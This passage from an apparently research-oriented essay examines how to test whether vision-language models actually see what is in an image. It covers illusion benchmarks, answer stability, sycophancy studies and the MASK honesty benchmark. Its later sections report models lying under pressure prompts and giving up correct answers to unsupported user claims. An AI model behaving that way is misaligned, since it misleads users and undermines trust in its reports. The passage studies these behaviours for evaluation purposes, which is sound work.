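| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.7 | 23.1 | 89.0 | 30.3 |
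| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 |

Sun and colleagues divide the drop from original to altered illusions by the corresponding drop for the plain versions. For GPT-5 this gives 87.3/44.3, or 1.97, which they take as a sign that the model's memory overrides what it sees. They attribute low ratios to weak vision or, for Claude Haiku 4.5, to reliance on the picture. The ratio is hard to interpret alone, because Haiku (0.23) and Qwen2.5-VL-3B (0.13) both score low even though Haiku does far better on the plain images.

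The sum of the two illusion scores is more informative. A model that called the lines equal in a share p of cases, whether or not they had been altered, would score p on the originals and 1 − p on the altered versions, for a total of 100%. None of the 15 models, including Haiku, has a total above 97%. Contradictory pairs also lower the total, so the models may have detected some alterations, but the averages give no sign of it. On the plain versions GPT-5's total is 149% and Haiku's is 145%, so both can often tell equal from unequal when nothing misleads them. Some individual illusions are exceptions. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 100% and 99% on the two versions of Müller-Lyer, but 100% and 0% on the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which surrounding circles make two equal circles look different in size.

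Telling GPT-5 to disregard prior knowledge and rely on the image seems mainly to have made it answer "different" more often, much as a shift in criterion would. Its score on altered size illusions rose from 2% to 66%, but its score on the originals fell from 98% to 14%, so the sum of the two fell from 100% to 80%. That drop casts doubt on Sun and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-5 could see the difference once it stopped relying on memory.

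Making the alterations larger did not help GPT-5 either, and it got only 0–5% of the altered illusions right at every strength. Its accuracy on the plain versions fell from 70% to 25% as the alterations grew, which is odd, since a larger difference should be easier to see. Sun and colleagues also used a subset of the images to find the strength at which people noticed the change about 95% of the time. Many models kept their old answer well beyond that strength. However, this threshold only measures whether people notice a change, and is not a human score on the same questions.

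In a last variation, Sun and colleagues showed the arrowheads without the lines and asked whether the lines were equal. All five OpenAI and Google models answered yes every time. The prompt allowed only yes or no, which left no easy way to answer that there were no lines.

### When expectation is part of seeing

People rely on expectation too, so it may seem unfair to penalize a model for doing so. Someone who sees a blurred red shape beside a plate will reasonably take it for a cup, and will usually be right. A person or model that ignored what kitchens usually contain would make more mistakes.

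Bayes' rule shows how much influence an expectation should have:

odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the visual evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the image would be if there were a red cup than if there were not. Suppose the odds of a red cup are 1 to 1 on a kitchen table and 1 to 99 on an operating table. With invented strengths of evidence, the probability of a red cup becomes:

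| View | Strength of evidence | Kitchen table | Operating table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup in plain view | 10,000 | 99.99% | 99% |
| Blurred red shape | 10 | 91% | 9% |
| No view of the tabletop | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| Tabletop clearly empty | 1/10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

The place should change the answer a lot when the view is poor and hardly at all when it is clear. A model that ignores the tabletop would stay at 50% and 1% in every row. A tester can check for this by photographing both kinds of table with and without a cup, blurring the photographs by several amounts, and seeing whether the gap between the answers for the two places closes as the view improves. People can decide which views count as clear.

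By this standard, the models in *CounterCount* relied too much on expectation. People had almost no trouble with the pictures, so the evidence was clear, yet the models gave the usual number for 39% of the altered ones. They still made some use of the evidence, since they got about half right. GPT-5's results on altered illusions look more like ignoring the evidence, because its score stayed near zero however large the change was. Some of the pictures used by Vo and colleagues are a less fair test, since people working under time limits scored from about 45% to 96%.

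A reasonable guess can still be poor evidence of what a model sees. If a model answers yes when asked whether a blurred shape in a kitchen is a cup, but no when the same shape is on an operating table, the setting determined the answer, even if the shape in the kitchen really was a cup.

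## Changes that should leave the answer alone

A model's answer to "Is there a red cup on the table?" should change if we recolour the cup green, but not if we trim two pixels from the edge of the photograph, reword the question as "Does the table have a red cup on it?", or first remark that trains are often late.

A verdict is stable if it survives irrelevant changes like these. With the threshold θ used earlier for Quine's sets, a model has a stable yes if it outputs yes in at least a share θ of runs, both before any change and after each change in the set. A yes may survive every rewording but not a slight shift in the photograph, so a tester who reports stability should list the changes. A model that outputs yes half the time under every wording has a constant rate but no stable verdict, because half is too low a share to count as a verdict.

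Three tests of stability work for any language model, with or without images:

| Test | What changes | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Only the random draw | Anything that affects every run alike, such as the wording or a habit of saying yes |
| Paraphrase | The wording of the question | Effects of the surrounding text |
| Neutral context | What comes before the question | Effects of the question's own wording |

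### Asking again in the same words

The usual measure for repeated sampling is pairwise agreement, the share of all pairs of answers that match. With k yeses among n yes-or-no answers, it is

agreement = [k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

Eight yeses in ten runs give 0.64, and ten in ten give 1.

Agreement between repeated answers rules out little besides chance. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an answer a *self-consistent error* if it is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning as it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that a detector based on the spread of repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. AUROC here is the probability that the detector ranks a random error as more uncertain than a random correct answer, so guessing gives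 0.5. The low score almost follows from the definition, since self-consistent errors have no spread to detect. More worryingly, these errors were at least as common in larger models.

Reasoning before answering also makes a model's errors more alike. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the network unchanged, and collected eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. Reasoning also made errors rarer, and taking the majority answer helped about as much in either mode. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the result applies to open questions such as "What colour is the cup?", where a reasoning model that gets the colour wrong is more likely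 to name the same wrong colour every time.

### Asking in other words

Paraphrasing tests whether the verdict depends on the exact wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks and gave them to 13 models. They turned off random sampling so that differences between answers would come from the wording.

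Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five points, and never by more than 7.3. Individual answers changed much more. Faghih and colleagues graded each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted, then compared the grade on the original wording with the most common grade across all wordings. For Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the two grades differed on 23% of the questions, but accuracy was 16.9% by either method because as many answers became right as became wrong. For GPT-4.1, the grades differed on 9% of the questions.

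Faghih and colleagues also report that up to 47% of questions received at least two different grades. This figure rises with the number of wordings tested. If each of eight rewordings had an independent 5% chance of changing the grade, about a third of all questions would show at least one change. Pairwise agreement does not depend on the number of wordings in this way, so it is better for comparing tests of different sizes.

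They also measured how often a model answered correctly under at least one wording, as a sign of knowledge that it sometimes fails to use. This works for questions with thousands of possible answers, where a lucky guess is unlikely, but not for the yes-or-no question about the red cup, where a model that guesses will soon be right under some wording.

### Do the wordings mean the same?

A changed answer is evidence of instability only if the meaning of the question stayed the same. Faghih and colleagues checked this more carefully than most. They used GPT-4.1-mini to write paraphrases and discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. They kept the rest only if GPT-4.1-mini judged that both questions asked for the same thing and a separate model found that each implied the other. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters on 92% to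 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

Even a small error rate matters when each question has many paraphrases. The lowest agreement was 92.4%, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with about eight paraphrases each. If the remaining 7.6% were faulty and the faults were independent, nearly half the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase.

Under a stricter filter, which also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, the share of GSM8K questions on which GPT-4.1's original answer differed from its majority answer fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. The share fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3 8B. Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings do not depend on the filter, which is fair for the weaker models, but the stricter filter removed a third to a half of the apparent instability in the two GPT-4.1 models.

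Whether a rewording leaves the answer unchanged can depend on the picture, so checking the text alone is not enough. In *UHP Detection*, Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) reworded statements about images partly by adding words such as "clearly" and "visible", which they treat as harmless. These words are harmless for a red cup in plain view, but if a jug almost hides the cup, "There is a red cup on the table" is true and "There is a clearly visible red cup on the table" is false. "Is the cup on the table red?" is also a good paraphrase of "Is there a red cup on the table?" when the table has one cup, but it has no straightforward answer when the table is empty. For *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026), people compared every pair of questions with the image, then corrected or discarded the faulty ones.

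The standard for whether two wordings mean the same thing has to come from people. By Quine's definition, two sentences have the same stimulus meaning for a speaker if the same scenes prompt the same verdicts on both. If a tester applied this definition to the model, every unstable verdict would count as a difference in meaning, and no model could ever fail the test. Applying it to people is fairly easy for observational claims. The tester can show people tables with the cup in plain view, half hidden, orange-red, or missing, and ask half the people about one wording and half about the other. If the verdicts match in all these scenes, the wordings are close enough.

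### Adding a sentence that does not matter

Another way to avoid changes of meaning is to leave the question alone and put something irrelevant in front of it. Wu and colleagues built their measure, Cross-Contextual Consistency or C3, on this idea. Before a word problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for example, they inserted "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." GPT-4.1 wrote the added sentences, which had to meet three requirements:

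- **Same topic.** The sentence stays within the subject and skill that the question tests. A separate model that saw only the sentences assigned about 96% of them to the right kind of task.
- **Neutral content.** The sentence neither supports nor contradicts any answer. On high-school statistics questions, 26 models gave about as many right answers with the sentences as without them.
- **Real variation.** The sentences differ from one another by more than their phrasing. A program compared their meanings numerically and rejected near-duplicates.

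The neutrality check is the weakest, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge. Average accuracy would stay the same if the sentences were neutral, but also if half helped and half misled. Researchers also need to check that the inputs actually differ, because software meant to alter them can leave them unchanged. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of altered images and questions, was designed to use 661,500 inputs per model, but only 384,069 were distinct.

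For the red cup, staying on topic conflicts with staying neutral, because a sentence about breakfast may make a cup seem more likely. To check a sentence, the tester can place it before the question with the tabletop completely hidden. If the model then says yes more often than it does without the sentence, the sentence isn't neutral. Sentences on unrelated subjects are safer but may be less revealing. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, random text from the web gave an AUROC of 0.801, compared with 0.823 for the tailored sentences and 0.792 for repeated sampling.

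The formula compares the answers to the original question x with the answers after n added sentences e₁ to eₙ:

C3(x) = 1 − D( P(Y | x), (1/n) Σᵢ P(Y | eᵢ, x) )

P(Y | x) is again the distribution of answers to the original question, and the other term is the average of the distributions that the added sentences produce. D is any measure, from 0 to 1, of the distance between two distributions, so a C3 of 1 means the answers did not shift.

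Wu and colleagues sampled 30 answers in each condition at temperature 1. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral on six benchmarks, and ten more models on the statistics questions only. The table gives the average AUROC for the 16 models. AUROC here is the probability that a question the model usually gets right scores higher than one it usually gets wrong. "Stated confidence" means the model rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

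| Benchmark | Repeated sampling | Paraphrase | Stated confidence | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 | 0.917 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (computer code) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 | 0.722 |
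| High-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 | 0.597 |

C3 has the highest average on every benchmark, but it beats repeated sampling by only 0.015 to 0.079. On the statistics questions it is not far above chance, and for four of the 16 models it does worse than repeated sampling.

For each of the 16 models on SVAMP, the table's paraphrase score is exactly 0.020 below its score for repeated sampling. Sixteen separately measured gaps would almost never match to three decimal places, so something is probably wrong with these figures. The table is therefore poor evidence that added context works better than paraphrase.

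None of the six benchmarks contains perceptual claims, so these results cannot show how well C3 works when a photograph settles the answer.

### The red cup in sixty runs

To apply C3 to the cup, a tester asks about one photograph 30 times and gets 29 yeses and one no. The tester then asks once after each of 30 neutral sentences and gets 21 yeses and nine noes. A simple choice for D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares of each answer:

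D = ½ ( |29/30 − 21/30| + |1/30 − 9/30| ) = 8/30 ≈ 0.27

C3 is therefore 1 − 0.27, or 0.73. If the sentences made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 1% of the time.

Wu and colleagues used a different distance, called maximum mean discrepancy. For yes-or-no answers, apart from a small correction for sample size, their version reduces to

C3 = 1 − (p − q)²

where p and q are the shares of yes without and with the added sentences. The squared difference is the same as the background effect used earlier to measure how observational a claim is, but with notes that ought to have no effect. For the cup it gives a C3 of 0.93. The same sixty answers thus score 0.73 or 0.93 depending on the distance, so a C3 score means little unless the tester names the distance.

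The averaging in the formula can also hide large effects. Suppose the cup is half hidden and the model answers yes 50% of the time. Three of six added sentences raise this to 90%, and the other three lower it to 10%. The average is still 50%, which gives a perfect C3 of 1, although every sentence changed the rate by 40 points. This can happen only if the rate has room to move both ways, and a model that already answers yes 97% of the time can hardly do so more often.

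The remedy is to measure the distance for each sentence separately and then average:

spread = (1/n) Σᵢ D( P(Y | x), P(Y | eᵢ, x) )

In this example the spread is 0.40. The tester needs several runs per sentence to measure it, because with one run each, the answers would be about half yes and half no, as they would if the model ignored the sentences and guessed. Even with ten runs per sentence, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.12 around a true rate of 50%.

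A model that guesses at random, with or without the sentences, would also have a C3 close to 1, because the formula measures only whether the answers shift. The tester should therefore report C3, the spread and the yes-rate in each condition.

### Moving the picture by two pixels

Photographs allow harmless changes that have no counterpart in text. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?" It answered yes, but switched to no after they shifted the image two pixels to the left. It also answered no when they kept the original image and asked, "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" The probability of "yes" changed by a large amount, so the two answers had not been nearly tied.

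They altered each image in 27 ways and ran the models with sampling turned off. For each kind of change, the table gives the percentage of images in *NaturalBench*, a benchmark of paired photographs, for which at least one such change altered the answer. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini come from 560 of the images.

| Change | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
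| Sideways shift of up to 16 pixels | 19 | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| Border added or trimmed, up to 16 pixels | 18 | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 15 | 16 | 17 | 14 |
| Shrinking to 90% of the size | 8 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Words printed on the image | 92 | 41 | 25 | 9 |

The printed words do not belong in a test of stability because some are instructions, such as "Answer 'No'" and "You must answer 'I don't know'", which give a model a reason to change its answer. Rotation is also doubtful for questions about left and right. The shifts and borders are better tests, and they changed the answer for about one image in six or more in three of the four models.

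The instability is concentrated in certain images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a single change altered the answer 7% of the time. If every image had been equally vulnerable, at least one of the 27 changes would have altered the answer for about 86% of images, but the actual figure was 36%. A tester with one photograph of a red cup could easily pick an unusually stable or unstable one, so the tester needs many photographs.

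LLaVA-1.5 appears to be the most stable model in the table, but that is probably partly because it tends to answer yes. Its small input size probably helps too, since scaling down a large photograph also shrinks a shift of a few pixels.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also had another model, Qwen3-8B, write ten rewordings of every question and translate it into 11 languages. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 71% of the answers stayed the same under all the image changes, 67% under all the rewordings and 61% under all the translations. Only 43% stayed the same under every change, though some of the failures may be due to faulty rewordings or translations. The correlation between stability under image changes and stability under rewording was just 0.26, so one test is a poor substitute for the other.

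Ezzati and colleagues combine the two kinds of change with polarity pairs. They ask the model whether "There is a cat in the image" is true and whether "There is no cat in the image" is true, first with harmlessly altered images and then with reworded statements. For each of the four resulting groups of answers, they calculate the pairwise agreement and the share that fit the model's original answer. Some false answers stayed the same when the words changed but not when the image did, and others showed the opposite pattern.

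A simple classifier trained on these scores detected false answers better than earlier methods that also used only the model's replies, with an AUROC up to 19 points higher than the best of them. Training it requires answers already marked as right or wrong. Still, this result is a good reason to report different stability tests separately instead of merging them into one number.

### Stable and wrong

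An answer that passes every test in this section can still be false. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 79% of the *NaturalBench* questions. It was right on 91% of those where its answer stayed the same under every change, and on about 69% of the rest. Stability is therefore useful evidence that an answer is correct, but about 4% of all the answers were stable under every change and still wrong.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, explain why harmless changes cannot expose some errors. Suppose a model reads every bar in a chart as 10 units too high. It will read a bar of 50 as 60 however many times the tester redraws the chart in other colours. To expose the error, the tester has to change the data in a way that should change the answer by a known amount. If the tester doubles the bar to 100, the model reports 110, which is not double its first reading of 60.

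Doubling does not expose every error either. A model that reads every bar as 20% too high would report 60 and then 120, as expected. Adding 20 to the bar would catch this error, because the model would report 84 instead of 60 + 20 = 80. In general, an edit fails to expose an error if the error and the expected change *commute*, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result. A harmless edit has an expected change of zero, which commutes with every error. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that doubling and adding together expose every error that consists of multiplying by a constant, adding a constant, or both.

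In a test on 900 chart questions, there were 97 cases where Qwen2.5-VL-7B was wrong even though its answers mostly agreed across redrawings of the chart. Because these cases were selected for that agreement, a test based on redrawing would have missed all 97. A test using edits that should have changed the answer caught 54% of them, but also wrongly flagged 14% of the correct answers.

Swapping two colours can also hide an error. Suppose a model calls red cups orange and orange cups red. If the tester recolours a cup from red to orange, the model's answer changes from "orange" to "red", and a program that checks only for the swap would find nothing wrong. A cycle of three colours, from red to orange to green and back to red, exposes the error. After the same recolouring, the model's "orange" should become "green", but it becomes "red". Khanbayov and Kurban compared the two methods on 150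 charts with six labels each. Cycling the labels flagged 44% of the charts, and swapping two labels flagged 5%.

A yes-or-no question has only two answers, so a model that always answered no when the cup was there and yes when it wasn't would still change its answer every time it should. Only someone who looked at the photographs would notice that the answers were wrong. Looking is easy for one red cup on one table, and the tester should do it. Tests that need no answer key are useful mainly when there are too many photographs to check.

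Training a model to be more stable is also risky. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, trained a model on the answers it gave most often. This made the model's answers more consistent but reduced its knowledge.

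## When the context changes the belief or the speaker

A remark about late trains should not affect a model's answer about the red cup, but some other additions to a conversation should. Suppose a tester shows a model the kitchen photograph and asks about the cup, and the model says yes, but it says no when the same photograph and question come at the end of a longer conversation. The model may be unstable, or the longer conversation may have given it a good reason to answer differently.

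### Why a verdict changes

The tester should first rule out chance by repeating both versions in new conversations and comparing how often the model answers "yes". If the rates differ, the words may refer to a different object in the new context. For example, if the user has just described a garden table visible through the window, "the table" may mean that one. In that case "no" is correct, and the model has not changed its judgment about the kitchen table. The tester can check for this by using a description that fits only one object, such as "the wooden table with the plate on it".

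The context may also have supplied evidence. A user who took the photograph might mention that the red object beside the plate is a candle holder. If the model then answers that there is no red cup, its verdict really has changed, and reasonably so. To test whether the remark changed the answer, the user can add that it was about another photograph. If it did, the answer should change back.

The model may also be playing a part. If a system prompt asks it to play a butler who insists that the table is always bare, it will say "There is nothing on the table" in character. It may still answer yes when the tester tells it to stop role-playing and asks whether something is on the table.

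Finally, the model may be deferring, which researchers call sycophancy: agreeing with the user whether or not the user is in a position to know. Deferring is easy to confuse with accepting evidence, because "I'm sure there's no red cup" both gives the model information and pressures it to agree. A retraction removes both the information and the pressure, so it can't show which one changed the answer. A better test is to have the user say, "I haven't seen the photograph, but I'm sure there's no red cup in it." This user has little evidence, so a model that still switches to no is probably deferring.

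Each follow-up needs its own copy of the conversation, or earlier follow-ups will affect the answers to later ones. The tester can resend the same history with a different last message.

### Playing a part or changing its mind

Tests for lying often establish what a model believes in one context and assume it believes the same thing in another. If the model contradicts that belief in the second context, the tester counts a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this can be a mistake, because the second context may have changed the belief.

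Their main example is about identity. They gave Google's Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They could get Gemini to drop the claim only with long questioning and convincing evidence, or with contrived prompts like those people use to get round safety training. When the system prompt was "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, it was enough to say "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" The same request almost always worked on the more elaborate characters in MASK, a benchmark for honesty.

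Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement "You are Qwen" changed what Gemini believed about itself. They reject the explanation that Gemini was just obeying its system prompt, because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. That argument is not decisive, because Gemini could treat "You are Qwen" as a standing instruction about how to present itself and "Pretend you are Qwen" as the start of a game that the user may end.

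They also asked four Google models whether various system prompts were likely to appear in real use. All except Gemma judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real developers, and all four judged the Qwen prompts far more plausible than the MASK ones. So the more plausible prompts were also the ones whose effects were hard to undo, which fits the idea that a plausible prompt changes beliefs and an implausible one starts a role-play. But this compares only a few kinds of prompt, and asking about plausibility may raise doubts the model would not otherwise have.

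A model can also be wrong about its own name unusually easily. Nothing in view settles the question, so the system prompt may be the best evidence available. In Quine's terms, a claim about the name leaves a lot of room for collateral information. A claim about a red cup in plain view leaves much less, because the photograph is in the context window alongside any false statement about it. A tester could check this by putting "The table in the photograph is bare" in the system prompt and seeing whether the model still denies that there is a cup after being asked to stop role-playing.

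That request itself changes the context by implying that the earlier answers were an act, and a deferential model might withdraw a sincere answer in response. The tester should therefore also send it after an ordinary conversation about the cup, where the model should still answer yes.

Smith and colleagues think that, for most purposes, questioning a model within a context is often enough to show what it believes there, provided its answers agree across rephrasings. This fails if the model is sustaining a lie, since it may give the same false answer every time. The tester then has to infer the belief from other contexts, and the Qwen example calls that inference into question.

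### How MASK elicits beliefs

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure whether models contradict their own beliefs, separately from whether those beliefs are true. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns one proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. To establish the model's belief, MASK asks it a neutral question about the proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, the model also answers two indirect questions. Another model works out what each answer implies. If the answers conflict, or the model does not know, MASK records "no belief" and cannot count the example as a lie.

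In a separate conversation, a human-written pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. MASK counts a lie if the model then makes a definite statement that contradicts its belief. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

A version for the red cup could ask the usual question three times, then ask "What would I have to move to clear the table?" and "Is there anything red near the plate?" The pressure prompt could have the model act as a letting agent's assistant writing to a landlord who expects a bare table.

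Ren and colleagues recognized that a pressure prompt might change the model's belief as well as its statement, so they excluded prompts that offer new evidence. Smith and colleagues object that this is not enough, because assigning a role can change a belief without any evidence, or lead the model to treat the scene as fiction. In one MASK example, the model is a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with false reassurance, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice. It may therefore have been writing a story that nobody was supposed to believe.

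To defend their labels, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards whether its last answer had been true, in a question meant to remove the pressure. Excluding evasive answers, GPT-4o's replies agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the statements usually contradicted what the model would say outside the scenario. It does not show that the model was trying to deceive anyone, because a model writing fiction would also admit afterwards that its statement was false.

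### When a user contradicts the picture

MASK keeps evidence out of its pressure prompts, but a user who contradicts a photograph usually provides some evidence by doing so. People are often right about what is on their own table, so a model should sometimes accept the user's correction.

How much a user's denial should lower a model's confidence depends on how clear the view is and how reliable the user is. Suppose a model says that a photograph shows a red cup, and a user who has seen the photograph and is right about such things 95% of the time says "no". That denial divides the odds of a red cup by 19. If the cup is in plain view and the odds start at 10,000 to 1, they fall to about 526 to 1, and the probability of a cup is still 99.8%. If the photograph shows only a blurred red shape and the odds start at 10 to 1, the probability falls from 91% to 34%, and the model should change its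 answer. If the user then repeats the denial more firmly, the probability should change little, because the user is relying on the same look at the same picture.

A model should also change a wrong answer when a user challenges it. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) measured how ten recent models changed their answers from right to wrong (*capitulation*) and from wrong to right (*correction*). A program drew the images, so the right answers were known exactly. They replayed each model's first answer, then added either an unsupported assertion from the user or, as a control, nothing. Over 32,270 challenges, capitulation ranged from 6.2 to 72.8 percentage points after adjusting for the control.

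Gemini 3.8 Flash capitulated least but also had the lowest correction rate, 15.4 points. Grok 4.6 capitulated about as rarely and accepted substantially more corrections, so it was better at telling good challenges from bad ones. Neither rate alone is enough to measure this ability. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (Rabby, 2026) found a similar trade-off in moral judgments about images, where models that corrected themselves more readily also introduced more errors.

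The capitulation rates probably overstate how often these models would retract a correct claim about a cup in plain view. The questions were about geometry and physics, and even the most accurate model got only 68.9% of them right. Some of the right answers must have been lucky guesses, which are reasonable to abandon.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of pushing a wrong answer: stating it flatly, presenting it as the user's belief, expressing conviction, claiming authority, and saying that other people agree. It tested five reasoning models on questions each had first answered correctly. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed to the user's wrong one.

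| Model | Flat statement | Conviction | All five, with the question | All five, after a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 67 | 53 | 60 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79 | 18 | 43 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 14 | 40 | 51 |
| Grok 4.2 | 53 | 25 | 37 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31 | 10 | 17 | 24 |

The first three columns of figures are for pressure applied in the same message as the question. Flat statements changed far more answers than expressions of conviction did, which is the reverse of what one would expect if social pressure caused most of the changes. This is possibly because a flat statement looks like information supplied with the picture, while a declaration of certainty looks like an opinion. If so, some of what Islam and colleagues call sycophancy is overreliance on the input.

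The rates also varied by subject. When signs of giving way in the written reasoning are counted, the average was 64% for yes-or-no questions about pathology images, 53% for reading clocks and 16% for questions about stereotypes. Clock reading is the closest to the red cup, but its average comes from very few cases. Grok had read 16 of the 62 clocks correctly before any pressure, GPT 14, Claude nine and Mistral one. On the pathology questions, a guess is right half the time, so a model that cannot read the slide may be sensible to trust a user who seems able to.

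On clocks, the model's reasoning most often first went wrong in describing the picture, although human annotators agreed less about this than about whether the model had given in. A tester should therefore not rely on asking a model under pressure to describe the photograph again, because the description may have changed along with the answer.

*FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,080 everyday photographs. For each photograph, the user asked three questions that described an object correctly, then seven that misdescribed it in the same way each time. On average, the models corrected the user in 56% of the turns with a misdescription when the error was about what the object was, such as calling a train a bus, in 41% when it was about a visible property such as colour, and in 15% when it was about location. The gap between the first two rates depended on which wrong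 words the user used, but the low rate for location was fairly robust.

A model that fails to correct a user's false description does not necessarily accept it. If someone asks "What is next to the green cup?" when the cup is not green, and the model answers "A plate", it may have understood which cup the user meant and answered the question. Ma and colleagues make this point and do not count such answers as errors. The model may also not have noticed the mistake. Asking directly "Is the cup green?" would show whether the model was only cooperating or accepts the false description, in which case its yes would be a wrong verdict.

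Experiments on text may understate the problem for images, since *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) reports more severe sycophancy about images than about text. Pressure can also come from sources other than the user. Jawaid and colleagues showed models three invented answers that all agreed, which gave the models no reason to trust them. All ten models capitulated more than they did after seeing real answers from other models. The real answers, which the models had some reason to trust, led to corrections in every model, and half the models showed no clear capitulation after seeing them.

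### Drift over long conversations

Answers can also change when no one disputes them. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question before and after another task. In some runs, the model debated another model or read its arguments for up to ten rounds, on moral dilemmas or on whether to answer a risky request. In others, it read up to 80,000 words by or about a political figure, or researched on the web, and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

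Geng and colleagues measured stated belief by having the model choose between two opposing statements. To measure behaviour, they had it choose an action or a software tool, and another model judged which side the choice favoured. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, then the percentage of behaviours that did. The persuasion figures are for arguments based on information, one of five techniques.

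| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
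| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

In the persuasion runs, most of the change in stated belief came in the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew. Beliefs and behaviour did not always change together: after doing research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated beliefs and 9.9% of its choices of action. Even matching percentages don't show that the same beliefs and actions changed.

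These are raw rates of change, so they include switches that would have happened anyway. A model that gave its usual answer 90% of the time would score 18% (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) without any change of belief, which is more than most of the reading and research figures. GPT-5's 72.7% is too high to explain this way, because two independent draws from the same pair of answers differ at most half the time. It could still have several causes, since ten rounds of argument can supply good reasons to switch, and a model that has just argued for one side of a debate may keep arguing for it when asked the question again. Geng and colleagues also chose risky requests on which the two models had disagreed, so these cases could easily go either way.

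Moral and political claims depend heavily on background information, so we should expect a model's answers about them to shift somewhat with context. Its answer about the red cup should hardly change. A tester could show the model the photograph, ask about the cup, have it read a long book about minimalist kitchens, and then ask again. The book is no evidence about what is on this table, so a large shift would be a clear failure.

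### Whose answer is it?

Suppose a model answers yes in 40 of 40 ordinary conversations about the photograph, but in only 4 of 40 in which it plays the butler. Pooling the answers gives a yes-rate of 55%, which is far from the rate in either group. One way to decide which answers to pool is to ask whether they come from the same speaker.

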